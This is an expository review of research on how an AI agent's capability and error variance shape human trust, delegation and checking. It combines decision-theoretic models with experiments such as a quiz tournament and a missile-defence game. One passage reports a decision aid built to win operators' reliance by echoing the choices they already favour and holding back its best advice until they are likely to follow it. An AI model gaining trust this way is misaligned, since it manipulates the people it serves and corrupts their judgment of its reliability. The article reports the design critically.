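# How an agent's capability and variance affect human reliance on it in shared tasks

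## What reliance, trust, capability and variance mean in a shared task

People share many tasks with machines that can do part of the work on their own. A pilot flies with an autopilot, a programmer writes code while a language model suggests the next lines, and a traveller may ask a software agent to plan and book a whole trip. In each case the person has to decide how much to leave to the machine and how closely to watch it. Engineers have studied this decision in cockpits and control rooms since the 1970s, and researchers in human-computer interaction now study it for AI. In this literature an agent is any system that acts on the task or contributes answers to it, from an aiming aid in a video game to a chat assistant that edits a database.

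Suppose two agents can help a person with the same job. One is almost always right, and the other is sometimes excellent and sometimes poor. The person has reason to rely more on the steady agent and check the erratic one more closely. But someone who relies on the steady agent for long enough may stop checking its work and miss a rare failure. The erratic agent may still do half of the work better than the person would, and the person loses that benefit by switching it off after a bad run. How the person should treat each agent also depends on how well they would do alone and how much time and effort checking takes.

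### Trust and reliance

Reliance is the act of leaving control with the agent, accepting its suggestion or handing it the task. Trust is what the person believes or reports. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004) whose definitions researchers still use, describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In a sequence the review borrows from social psychology, beliefs about the agent shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use the agent, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow.

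Trust does not fully determine reliance. An operator who trusts an autopilot may not have time to switch it on, or setting it up may take more effort than it saves. Lee and See report that operators inclined towards manual control when they had high confidence in themselves and low trust in the system, and towards automation when they had low self-confidence and high trust. Someone who is tired or lacks expertise may hand work to a system they rate poorly because doing it themselves would be too hard.

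*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) measured both trust and intended reliance. Its 56 participants, mostly computer science students, answered questions about short videos and then inspected an answer that the website presented as an AI's. They rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose what they would do on a similar task: reject the AI's help, use it but check the output, or delegate fully. When a person's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about fifteen times higher. Yet people kept control in 172 of the 217 trials (79.3%) where they rated their trust 3 or 4. When they rated it 4, they chose to check the output in 37 of 64 trials.

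The choices were hypothetical, and checking takes no effort in a questionnaire, so people at work probably check less than the respondents said they would. Using an answer after checking it is also partial reliance, so the clear gap Chiatti and colleagues found is only between high trust and full handover.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. They argue that trust ratings do not measure this, since a person can trust a system highly without distinguishing its good advice from its bad. A study that reports only a trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence about reliance.

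### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the agent's actual capability. Lee and See plot trust against capability. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, points above it are overtrust, and points below it are distrust. They also define resolution, which is how finely trust changes as capability changes. A person who rates their trust in every agent at seven out of ten may be right on average but still unable to say which agent to use.

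Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two failures of reliance, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, which they most often attribute to false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

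Recent studies of AI usually count a case as overreliance when a person follows the agent and it is wrong, and as underreliance when a person rejects the agent and it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is an action, not a feeling. Their example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole despite having the expertise to do otherwise.

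Judging reliance case by case can be misleading, especially when the agent is very good. Suppose an agent is right 99 times in 100, and checking an answer takes as long as working it out. A person who accepts all 100 answers also accepts every wrong one, which the usual measure counts as complete overreliance. Yet accepting them all may have been sensible. Lee and See write that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong. The term "complacency" takes the odds into account. It means monitoring a system less than its risk of failure warrants, so outcomes alone don't show whether an operator was complacent. How much monitoring the risk warrants is a question for decision theory.

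### Four forms of shared task

What a researcher can observe of reliance depends on how person and agent divide the work.

In continuous shared control, the person and the agent act on the same controls at the same moment. In *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2020) had 30 people defend cities from falling missiles in 90-second rounds. An agent aimed the crosshair, the person could override it at any time, and only the person could fire. The study measured how many seconds per round the person steered. People steered for 1.02 seconds with a near-flawless agent and 27.68 seconds with the worst one, slightly more than the 25.12 seconds they steered with no agent. Other experiments measure the intervention rate, which is how often the person takes over. Neither measure distinguishes a person who is watching closely without steering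 from one who has stopped looking, and Daronnat and colleagues propose logging monitoring time as well.

In another arrangement, the agent makes a suggestion and the person accepts or edits it. The acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of reliance here, because a person who agrees with the agent may already have known the answer. For that reason, 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had people commit to an answer, then see the advice, then answer again. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) used this sequence in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced trivia players and 16 AI agents. Teams gave their own answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, with confidence scores and explanations, before choosing a final one. Adoption of AI answers ranged from 28% to 86%. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and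 a wrong suggestion misled them in 1.7% of cases. Calculating these last two figures requires a record of the first answer, which doesn't exist when a programmer accepts a line of suggested code.

Handing over a whole task differs from taking advice because the system may also plan and carry out actions for the person (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). The person decides whether to delegate before there is any output to judge. Delegation is measured by the share of tasks that people hand over, called the delegation rate, or by a stand-in for it. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 50 students did 16 jobs, such as writing a post or deleting a user, in a website-management application with a built-in chat assistant. Another 23 students worked without the assistant. The study counted messages to the assistant during each job. The count did not differ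 significantly between reading, creating, updating and deleting records, although deletions are the hardest to undo. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation. This makes it hard to compare two agents by giving each its own small group of users, because the users can easily differ more than the agents do.

There is little evidence on what happens when people actually hand decisions to an AI. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports that a meta-analysis of more than 100 human-AI experiments found only a small subset in which people delegated decision authority in a structured way. Gor and colleagues supply one of the few cases where the same people both let AI agents answer alone and took suggestions from them. On some questions the agents could answer without permission, and a team could stop them only by muting them. One agent interrupted a question early with "Willy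 Wonka", at 90% confidence, when the answer was Christ, and the team muted it for the rest of the game. Muted agents still offered suggestions on the questions where humans made the final decision. A team could therefore refuse an agent's unsupervised actions and still use its suggestions, a difference that a single reliance score for that agent would have hidden.

Teammates who act side by side each make their own moves towards a common result, so a person has no control to hand over. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, put a person and an AI agent in a circular arena where both chased moving targets worth different numbers of points and tried to get a high team score. Reliance in this setting shows only in the targets that a person leaves to the partner. Researchers study it indirectly, through each partner's share of the score, through "steals", in which the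 agent intercepts a target the person was already chasing, and through which of two agents people say they prefer. Preference is the least direct of these, since people may like a partner for reasons unrelated to leaving it work. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, distinguish such teamwork from using an AI tool and say it aims for a result that neither side could reach alone. This result is usually called synergy, meaning that the team does better than the better of the two would do alone.

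### Capability and three kinds of variance

Capability is the agent's average performance when it works alone. A near-optimal agent performs close to the best possible level on almost every trial. Performance variance is how much the agent's results scatter around its average, and it comes in several patterns that call for different behaviour from the person.

An agent that answers 80% of questions correctly can vary in different ways. Its errors may scatter randomly from trial to trial, so that every question carries the same 20% risk. Unless the agent signals uncertainty, the person can then do no better than treat every answer alike. Its accuracy may instead change over time, perhaps falling from 95% in the morning to 65% in the afternoon after a software update. A person who notices the change can rely on the agent early and take over later. Or its accuracy may differ across kinds of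 task, as when it answers every history question correctly but only 60% of the music questions. The person then has to learn the error boundary, the line between the cases the agent gets right and those it gets wrong.

All three agents have the same capability, but they differ in how much experience helps a person decide when to rely on them. Experience helps when performance varies predictably over time or by function, and Lee and See have a term for trust that follows each pattern. Trust has temporal specificity when it follows changes in an agent's performance from moment to moment, and functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions rather than the whole system. People's trust shows some functional specificity. Lee and See report that faults in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar, independent controllers, and the quiz teams muted their AI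 teammates up to 30% more on topics where the agents were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people also delegated more on travel tasks and questions about images than on grammar. Following change over time seems harder because trust has inertia. It falls gradually after a fault and recovers gradually after the repair, so it can lag behind an agent that changes quickly.

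Systematic error is the same each time, so a person can learn to correct for it. If an agent always aims too high and to the right, its partner can learn to pull the crosshair down and to the left. Lee and See cite experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable effects lowered trust more than a large constant one, and note that people continue to rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance. People can also learn about an agent's errors by being told about them, without experiencing them first. In *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) studied sixty command-and-control teams, each with one human operator and two software agents. Operators who learned about the agents' errors calibrated their trust better and performed better, though too much of this information overloaded them.

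The difference has a simple mathematical form. If an agent aims at a point, its average squared miss is

mean squared error = bias² + variance

where the bias is the constant offset and the variance measures the scatter around it. Working alone, an agent pays for both terms. With a person beside it who has learned the offset, most of the bias can go, while the scatter stays, because nobody can correct a miss whose direction they do not know yet. Two agents with equal scores on a solo test may therefore be worth quite different amounts to a team. Unevenness across tasks can move from one side to the other. An agent that fails on every music question looks highly variable in the statistics, but to someone who has found its error boundary it is entirely predictable.

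### When the unsteady agent is also the weaker one

An experiment that makes an agent more variable can unintentionally make it less accurate too. If the agent's bias stays fixed while its scatter grows, its total error also grows. Variance and accuracy are even more closely linked in tasks with right and wrong answers. For an agent that is right with probability p on each trial, the variance from trial to trial is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at 80% accuracy and about 0.01 at 99%. Above 50%, making such an agent more accurate always reduces its variance.

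In the missile game, low-variance agents hit roughly 70% of their targets when they played alone, and high-variance agents hit roughly 30%. People steered for 5 to 11 seconds a round with the low-variance agents and 24 to 28 seconds with the high-variance agents. It is unclear from this comparison alone whether people steered more because the high-variance agents were inconsistent or because they had poor aim.

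To separate the effects of capability and variance, a researcher has to keep average performance the same while changing the pattern of errors. Daronnat and colleagues did this within each pair of agents, using simulations to match a systematically biased agent with an unbiased one of similar accuracy. In a separate experiment, reported in *Impact of agents' errors on performance, reliance and trust in human-agent collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey compared agents that performed similarly but made different errors: some chose the wrong priorities, some left things out and some aimed less accurately. Participants may still see matched agents perform differently. Over 20 trials, an agent with a true accuracy of 80% will quite often get 14 right, and quite often 18. A person may therefore see one of two equally capable agents succeed 70% of the time and the other 90%, and will reasonably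 rely on them differently. In short experiments with few participants, researchers can mistake this chance difference for an effect of variance.

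## How much a rational operator would rely on an agent

A researcher needs a standard of comparison to call someone's reliance excessive. Decision theory supplies an idealised operator who learns as much about the agent as the evidence allows, then takes the option with the best expected result. The calculations below show how much each kind of mistake worsens that result, and that a few habits that look careless are sensible. They are not evidence of what people do.

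### Handing over a whole task

Let L be the cost of a failed task, and k the extra cost of delegating, such as the time it takes to write instructions, minus whatever work delegating saves. A person who succeeds with probability p_H should hand the task to an agent that succeeds with probability p_A when

p_A − k/L > p_H

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an agent is right 80% of the time, and a failure takes an hour to repair. The agent's higher accuracy saves an average of six minutes of repair per task, so delegating is worthwhile unless it takes over six minutes longer than doing the work by hand. An agent that saves 12 minutes per task before repairs is worth using even if it is right only 55% of the time. Someone who hands work to an agent weaker than themselves may therefore be relying on it appropriately.

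Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, derive the same kind of threshold for replacing a chat assistant with an agent that does the task itself. The agent's reliability has to exceed the chat assistant's by the extra time and effort of using the agent, divided by the loss from a failure. When the agent takes more effort to use, the margin it needs shrinks as failures become more serious.

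This rule uses only the agent's average success rate. Variance matters if the person can tell the agent's good cases from its bad ones. For example, two agents might both succeed on 80% of tasks, but agent A has an 80% chance on every task, while agent B is always right on 80% of tasks and always wrong on the rest. A person who delegates everything gets 80% with either agent. A person who recognises B's bad cases can do those themselves and get 70% of them right, which raises the team's success rate to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 94%. Agent A has no bad cases to pick out, so the team stays at 80%.

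That last step assumes that the person, too, has the same 70% chance of being right on every task. People usually know some answers better than others. Someone who is certain on 40% of tasks and picks at random between two answers on the rest is also right 70% of the time. If they keep the tasks they are sure of and give A the rest, the team is right 88% of the time. The team gains when the accuracy of either the person or the agent varies across tasks and somebody can tell on which tasks it is higher.

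The person has to recognize B's bad cases fairly well, but not perfectly. If they hold back a share q of the bad cases and mistakenly hold back a share r of the good ones, the team's accuracy is 0.80 + 0.14q − 0.24r. Catching 80% of the bad cases and wrongly holding back 10% of the good ones gives 88.8%. Holding back tasks at random gives lower accuracy than delegating everything.

People may not easily recognise the cases an AI will get wrong. Kandul (2023) asked participants to predict whether spaceship landings flown by people or by an AI would succeed. Participants predicted the AI's results less well than the human pilots', underestimated this difference, and at times overrated their skill at predicting the AI. Someone who misjudged an AI this way would keep the wrong tasks for themselves, with some confidence in the choice.

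*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) splits the gap between a person's score and the rational score into reliance loss, which comes from following the agent too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. It separates the two using the score a rational person would get if they had to accept the agent's answers exactly as often as the real person did but could choose which ones to accept.

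A person who accepts all of agent B's answers scores 80%. That is the best possible score for someone who accepts everything, so the 14-point gap to the ideal 94% is all reliance loss. Another person accepts the right number of answers, 80%, but picks them at random. They score 78%, and their 16-point gap is all discrimination loss. Advice to rely less on the agent would help the first person only if they could also spot its bad cases, and it would not help the second.

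The claim that only the average matters also assumes that each task counts separately. Suppose a product works only if five consecutive steps are all correct. An agent with an independent 80% chance of getting each step right succeeds 33% of the time. An agent that gets everything right on four days out of five, and everything wrong on the fifth, succeeds 80% of the time. If one correct attempt out of five is enough, the first agent does better, succeeding more than 99.9% of the time while the second still succeeds 80% of the time. So a preference for erratic agents, which appears in experiments on choosing forecasters, is not always a mistake.

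### Blending two estimates

In many tasks the person does not have to choose between their own answer and the agent's. If both estimate a quantity, such as an angle or a price, the person can settle somewhere between the two. When both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight for each is proportional to the inverse of its variance:

weight on agent = (1/σ_A²) / (1/σ_A² + 1/σ_H²)

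σ_A and σ_H are the standard deviations of the agent's and the person's errors, roughly how far off each typically is. The variance of the blend is 1 / (1/σ_A² + 1/σ_H²), which is always lower than the variance of either estimate alone.

Suppose a person's errors have a standard deviation of 15 degrees, one agent's have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and another's 48. The agents' figures come from a ball-catching experiment that varied the agent's consistency, and the person's figure is an assumption. The 10-degree agent should get a weight of 0.69, which reduces the error from 15 degrees for the person alone to 8.3 for the team. The 48-degree agent should get a weight of 0.09, which reduces the error only to 14.3 degrees. A rational person would therefore still give the erratic agent a little weight, but would lose little by switching it off.

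Relying too much on the erratic agent greatly increases error. A person who always averages their own estimate with the agent's has an error of 9.0 degrees with the steady 10-degree agent, which is close to the best possible, and 25.1 degrees with the erratic 48-degree agent, which is much worse than working alone. Relying too little does the most harm with the steady agent. Someone who gives each agent half the optimal weight adds 2.1 degrees of error with the steady agent and 0.2 with the erratic one. With the steady agent, this person's error is 10.4 degrees, slightly worse than the agent's error alone.

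Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, found this second mistake in the laboratory. Across two experiments, 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial adviser's judgment and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured influence as the distance the person moved towards the adviser, divided by the distance between the person's first answer and the adviser's. This fraction is the weight in the formula above. Each person worked with seven advisers that differed in accuracy, average confidence and how well their confidence tracked their accuracy.

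Participants adjusted to the different advisers, and advice generally improved their answers. They still fell well short of a benchmark that computed the best possible answer on each trial from everything the participants knew. They gave too much weight to their own judgment and confidence, and they often failed to apply their general knowledge of an adviser to individual trials. The shortfall was largest with the better advisers. It persisted when Zonca and colleagues told participants the adviser's characteristics and their own, so ignorance of those characteristics does not explain it.

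An agent's confidence can help a person use a highly variable agent by showing when it is likely to be accurate. Suppose the 48-degree agent has a standard deviation of 10 degrees on half the trials and 67 on the other half. If it gives no sign of which trials are which, a person who gives it the same weight on every trial can get the team's error no lower than 14.3 degrees. If it reliably signals its good trials, the person can weight it heavily on those and nearly ignore it on the rest, which reduces the team's error to 11.9 degrees. Agent B has the same advantage in the task with right and wrong answers.

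### When person and agent know the same things

The blending formula fails if the two estimates share errors. Two doctors who read the same blurred X-ray may agree because the blur misled both. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* by supposing that the person and the agent each see some clues from a common pool and average them. The overlap, λ, is the fraction of the agent's clues that the person already has. When λ is zero the estimates are independent, and when it is one the agent adds nothing.

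Suppose the agent's errors have a standard deviation of 20 degrees and the person's have one of 15. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average of the two estimates has an error of 12 degrees. If the person already has 90% of the agent's information, the best average has an error of 14.9 degrees. A person who is unaware of this overlap will use the formula for independent errors and give the agent a weight of 0.36. They will believe their error is 12 degrees, but it will be 15.4, which is worse than the 15 they would have had without the agent.

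Amin and colleagues express this as a balance. The benefit of an agent equals the value of the new information it brings, minus a penalty for using that information badly. A perfectly rational person pays no penalty and so never loses by seeing the agent's advice, since they could always ignore it. A person who treats shared evidence as independent confirmation can lose. In the model, what should happen as agents improve then depends on the overlap:

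- With little overlap, even this imperfect person gains from a weak agent, until the agent becomes so good that it should work alone.
- With moderate overlap, a weak agent does harm, a stronger one helps, and a very strong one should work alone.
- With high overlap, the person should never use the agent as an adviser, and the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the agent alone.

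This result depends on the person not learning to use the agent better. It also depends on the overlap staying constant as agents improve. Amin and colleagues derive that constant overlap by assuming that a better agent draws more clues at random from the same pool. An agent that gains access to a new kind of evidence, such as images, would change the overlap.

An agent can be valuable to a team without being better than the person, because two independent sources can provide stronger evidence together than either does alone. In one medical example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, too low to justify treatment in many cases. Two independent flags raise it to 83.1%.

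### Correcting a systematic error

Whether an agent's error comes from bias or variance matters because a person can learn to correct for bias. An agent with a bias of 12 degrees and a scatter of 5 has a typical error of √(144 + 25) = 13 degrees, the same as an agent with no bias and a scatter of 13. Once the person has learned the biased agent's offset and subtracts it, the remaining error is 5 degrees, while the unbiased agent's error is still 13.

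If a rational person whose own error is 15 degrees blends their input with the agent's, they give the corrected agent a weight of 0.90, and the team's error is 4.7 degrees. They give the unbiased but scattered agent a weight of 0.57, and the team's error is 9.8 degrees.

A person can learn the offset in a few trials when scatter is small. If they can see exactly how far the agent missed, correcting for the offset after one trial cuts the biased agent's expected error from 13 degrees to 7.1, and after four trials to 5.6. With a scattered agent that has no bias, treating a single miss as a constant offset and correcting for it raises the expected error from 13 degrees to 18.4. A rational person would therefore wait for several misses in the same direction before correcting, and for more of them when the agent's results scatter more.

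### Learning how reliable the agent is

Up to this point the operator has known how good the agent is. People usually have to find out by watching it. The standard benchmark treats each outcome as a success or failure with a fixed but unknown probability, and applies Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The person's initial expectation p₀ counts as if it came from S imaginary earlier trials. After c successes and f failures, the estimated success rate should be

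(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

An operator who expects an agent to succeed 80% of the time, and gives that expectation the weight of ten trials, should raise the estimate to 85% after seeing nine successes and one failure. One more success would raise it to 85.7%, and one more failure would lower it to 81.0%. The failure moves the estimate almost six times as far because it is more surprising. A sharp fall in trust after a good agent makes a single error is therefore irrational only if it is sharper than the evidence warrants.

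In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people worked with a simulated AI that was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about images, with ten trials of each. S was estimated from what people said they would believe after one correct or one incorrect answer. People then revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. A belief ten points higher at the end of one task went with a starting belief about three points higher in the next.

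The study counts this carry-over as an error because it assumes a rational operator would reset completely between tasks. That standard seems too strict, since the same system appeared to do all three tasks, and for most software good work on one task is some evidence about another. The carry-over misled people here because the experimenters had set the three accuracies separately, which participants could not have known at the outset.

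*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses the same data and finds that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change after feedback. The slope against the Bayesian benchmark was 0.95 among the reports that did change, compared with 0.49 overall. Selecting the reports that moved also selects for larger movements, so the 0.95 does not show that people update almost perfectly when they update. Biswas and colleagues also note that an unchanged slider may hide a small change in belief that the person did not bother to enter. Still, the average slope does not show whether updating is sluggish because everyone updates about half as much as the benchmark, or because most feedback produces no visible response and the rest produces a nearly full one.

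Even a perfect Bayesian learns slowly about rare failures. The chance of an agent completing 50 trials without a failure is about 8% if it succeeds 95% of the time, 60% if it succeeds 99% of the time, and 95% if it succeeds 99.9% of the time. Fifty trials without a failure are therefore decent evidence against a 95% success rate, but they barely distinguish 99% from 99.9%, even though the 99% agent fails ten times as often. By contrast, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has an 89% chance of failing at least once in ten trials. Experiments that last a few dozen trials can show whether people learn that an agent is mediocre, but can hardly show whether they learn how often a near-optimal agent fails.

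### When checking pays

Suppose checking one output costs 1 unit, a check catches 90% of failures, and a failure that slips through costs 30. Checking saves 0.9 × 30 = 27 units each time the agent has failed and nothing when it has not. It pays only if

failure rate > 1 / (0.9 × 30) = 3.7%

A check costs 1 unit. It is worth 5.4 units when the agent fails 20% of the time but only 0.27 when the agent fails 1% of the time, so a rational operator would check the first agent's work but leave the second's unchecked, accepting that some of its failures will get through. People in the experiments on attention also check a near-optimal agent less than a poor one, and that difference alone does not show complacency.

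Higher stakes can reverse the conclusion. If a missed failure loses 300 units, the threshold drops to 0.37%, and the operator should check the 99% agent every time. The operator's skill at checking matters just as much. If they catch only 30% of failures, the threshold for a 30-unit failure rises to 11%. Operators who know they are bad at finding rare errors therefore have a reason to check less, which is a problem for anyone who relies on human review as the safeguard. Improving the check or automating part of it may then help more than urging people to be vigilant.

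The operator does not know the failure rate in advance, so the decision to check changes as they learn. Someone who starts with no idea of the agent's accuracy (S = 2 and p₀ = 50% in the formula above) estimates the failure rate at 1/27 after 25 successes in a row, which equals the 3.7% threshold. After one more success, not checking has the lower expected cost. If the 27th trial then fails, the estimate rises to 6.9%, and checking is worthwhile again until the total reaches 53 trials with no further failure.

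This rule treats each trial as if it were the last. A person who expects to use the agent for thousands of tasks should check for longer, because each check also improves later decisions. If the agent may change, for example after a software update, they should keep checking a sample of its work indefinitely, because otherwise they may never find out that their old estimate no longer holds.

### How trust follows performance over time

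The calculations so far describe what an operator should do. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, tried to describe what operators do. They started from decision field theory, a psychological model in which a person's preference builds up from moment to moment until it crosses a threshold and produces a choice. In their version, the person prefers automatic control to the extent that their trust in the automation exceeds their confidence in themselves:

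preference = trust − self-confidence

At each step the person updates a belief about how capable the automation is. Trust then moves part of the way towards that belief:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × current belief + noise

Self-confidence follows the same rule, based on the person's belief about their own manual control. The number s sets the inertia. At s = 1 trust follows the belief immediately, and at s = 0 the belief has no effect on trust. The person switches from automatic to manual control only when preference falls below −θ, and switches back only when it rises above θ, so small changes in trust have no visible effect on reliance.

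Suppose that the automation's capability exceeds the operator's by 0.3 on the model's scale, and that a fault suddenly puts it 0.3 below. With Gao and Lee's values of s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, no noise, and an operator who sees the fault clearly, preference for the automation falls from 0.3 to 0, then −0.15, −0.23, −0.26 and −0.28. The operator takes over at the fifth step, when preference drops below −θ, whereas an ideal operator would take over at the first. A fault that lasted three steps would not change the operator's reliance. A fault that put the automation 0.9 below would make the operator switch immediately.

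The model also covers automation that people can judge only while using it. An air traffic controller can still see a radar display while ignoring it, but nobody can see how well a photocopier sorts pages without using the sorter. If operators switch off this second kind of automation after a fault, they get no further evidence, and their belief drifts back towards their initial impression. At the rate Gao and Lee used, the belief moves only 2% of the remaining distance per step. In their simulations, operators returned quickly to repaired automation that they could always observe, and much more slowly to repaired automation that they could observe only by using it. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why trust recovered fully in some earlier experiments and not in others.

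The same mechanism can lead a person to rely less on an erratic agent than on a steady one with the same average performance, even if they learn sensibly from everything they see. The erratic agent is more likely to have a bad run early on. If the person then switches it off, they stop seeing its good results, so nothing corrects their low opinion of it.

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and could choose between automatic and manual control. In some trials, either the automatic or the manual control had faults. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much operators used the automation across four conditions. It also reproduced the finding that people usually spent either all of a four-minute trial under automatic control or none of it. In the simulations, the probability of using automation followed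 an S-shaped curve. It was about 61% when trust and self-confidence were equal, and 88% when trust was 0.3 higher.

The model fits the data well, but this is a modest test because Gao and Lee chose several of the parameter values by searching for those that matched the same data. They say the model needs validation on other tasks. Its greatest simplification is representing capability as a single number. An operator in the model can't trust an agent on history questions and distrust it on music, so the operator and agent B can't reach 94% as a team. The operator also can't use the agent and check its output, because control is either automatic or manual. Finally, the model has no counterpart to S in the Bayesian formula, so belief moves just as far after the thousandth observation as after the tenth, whereas a rational learner's estimate becomes steadier with experience.

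Stakes enter the model only through the threshold θ, which Gao and Lee expect to be higher for risky decisions. A higher threshold makes people slower to switch in either direction, but not more inclined to take control when a failure would be serious. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), risk has a direct effect. People watched a robot pick up objects and could intervene to stop it. In the fitted model, they intervened less as their trust grew, and their intervention rate was more sensitive to trust for riskier objects. The robot always succeeded in these experiments, so they provide no evidence of how people respond to its failures.

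Heintzman and Williams (2021), in *A Predictive Autonomous Decision Aid for Calibrating Human-Autonomy Reliance*, extended the model so that a person's belief in a decision aid also rises when the aid agrees with what they had already chosen and falls when it disagrees, whatever its accuracy. They designed an aid to exploit this. When it estimates that the operator is not relying on it, it suggests the option it expects the operator to pick, and it saves its best advice for when the operator is likely to follow it. The aid improved results, but only with simulated operators whose choices came from a data set of gambling decisions. If real people respond the same way, an agent can gain their reliance by agreeing with them, and their rising trust will not show that they have learned how capable it is.

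## Experiments that vary how accurate the agent is

Researchers can test whether people rely more on a better agent by giving different people agents of different accuracy and recording what they do. Random assignment prevents cautious people from choosing the stronger agents, so a consistent difference in reliance comes from the agents. In the experiments below, people usually rely more on more accurate agents, but their reliance changes less than the accuracy does and depends heavily on whether they can work out where the agent fails.

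### Overall accuracy

*Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which 45 people monitored gauges, answered radio calls, managed pumps and kept a target centred, all at once, in a simulation. They completed five six-minute scenarios that ranged from fully manual to fully automated. Each person worked with automation that was 50%, 70% or 99% reliable. The researchers told everyone that the automation could fail, but not how often. Performance was generally better with more reliable automation. After each scenario, participants said which level of automation they would have picked, and those who had seen it fail consistently shifted their preference to a lower level.

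This is weak evidence about how much accuracy matters. Participants stated a preference but never controlled the level. Each reliability group had only about 15 people, and the statistical tests appear to treat each person's scenarios as independent observations, which would make the difference between groups look more certain than it is. Only the automated tracking failed, and an on-screen signal marked each failure. People in the 99% group therefore had little reason to keep watching the tracking, and the study did not test whether they would have missed a failure without a signal.

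Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured reliance in money, which gives a clearer effect size. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt, of which one, three or five failed. For each new diagram, participants then stated the most they would pay for a chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. A random draw set the price, and participants bought the chance only if they had bid at least that much, so their best strategy was to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

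The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Both drops were statistically significant but small. Someone who treated the observed success rates as the true rates and cared only about average winnings would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Compared with this benchmark, participants underbid by 18 cents for the best tool and 4 cents for the worst.

Participants wrote their own prompts in the bidding phase, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's. That doubt would reduce every bid by the same proportion. But bids for the worst tool were 78% of bids for the best one, while its observed success rate was only 56% as high, so doubt about prompts cannot explain the whole pattern. If participants learned each tool's success rate by Bayesian updating, a six-cent difference in bids after ten observations would imply a prior with the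 weight of about 23 earlier trials. People seem to have arrived with firm views about AI tools that changed only a little after ten demonstrations.

Poor memory is an unlikely explanation, because participants saw a summary of the tool's errors before they bid. Such figures matter alongside experience. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports large randomised experiments that varied both the accuracy people were told a model had and the accuracy they then saw. The researchers recorded how often people changed their predictions to match the model's and asked how much they trusted it. Both the stated and the observed accuracy affected trust. Because Anthis and colleagues gave people a figure and a demonstration together, their experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

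### Delegating unseen answers and adopting seen ones

In the experiments so far, people judged an agent as a whole. In the quiz tournament that Gor and colleagues ran, teams made two decisions about the same agents. They chose whether to delegate to an agent by leaving it unmuted on "toss-up" questions, where it could interrupt and answer for the team, and whether to adopt its suggestions on "bonus" questions, where the humans made the final decision.

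The 16 agents ranged from 30% to 80% accuracy. Teams knew them only by nicknames and learned about them by watching them play. Before each round, the teams took turns picking two agents each. In the in-person tournament, pick order tracked the points the agents earned fairly closely (correlation 0.76). Online the correlation was 0.57, which is not statistically significant with only eight agents.

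Recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted an agent. A correct toss-up answer earned ten points, while a wrong interruption lost five and barred the team from the question. Agents were wrong in 29.4% of their toss-up answers and humans in 20.0%. If every wrong answer lost five points, an agent's answer earned about 5.6 points on average and a human's 7.0. Leaving an agent unmuted therefore raised the team's score on questions the humans would not have answered, but lowered it on many that they would have.

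Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them active throughout. Together the eight captured 79% of the gain available with perfect foresight. The estimate is uncertain because nobody can know whether a human would have answered a question correctly after an agent had spoiled it.

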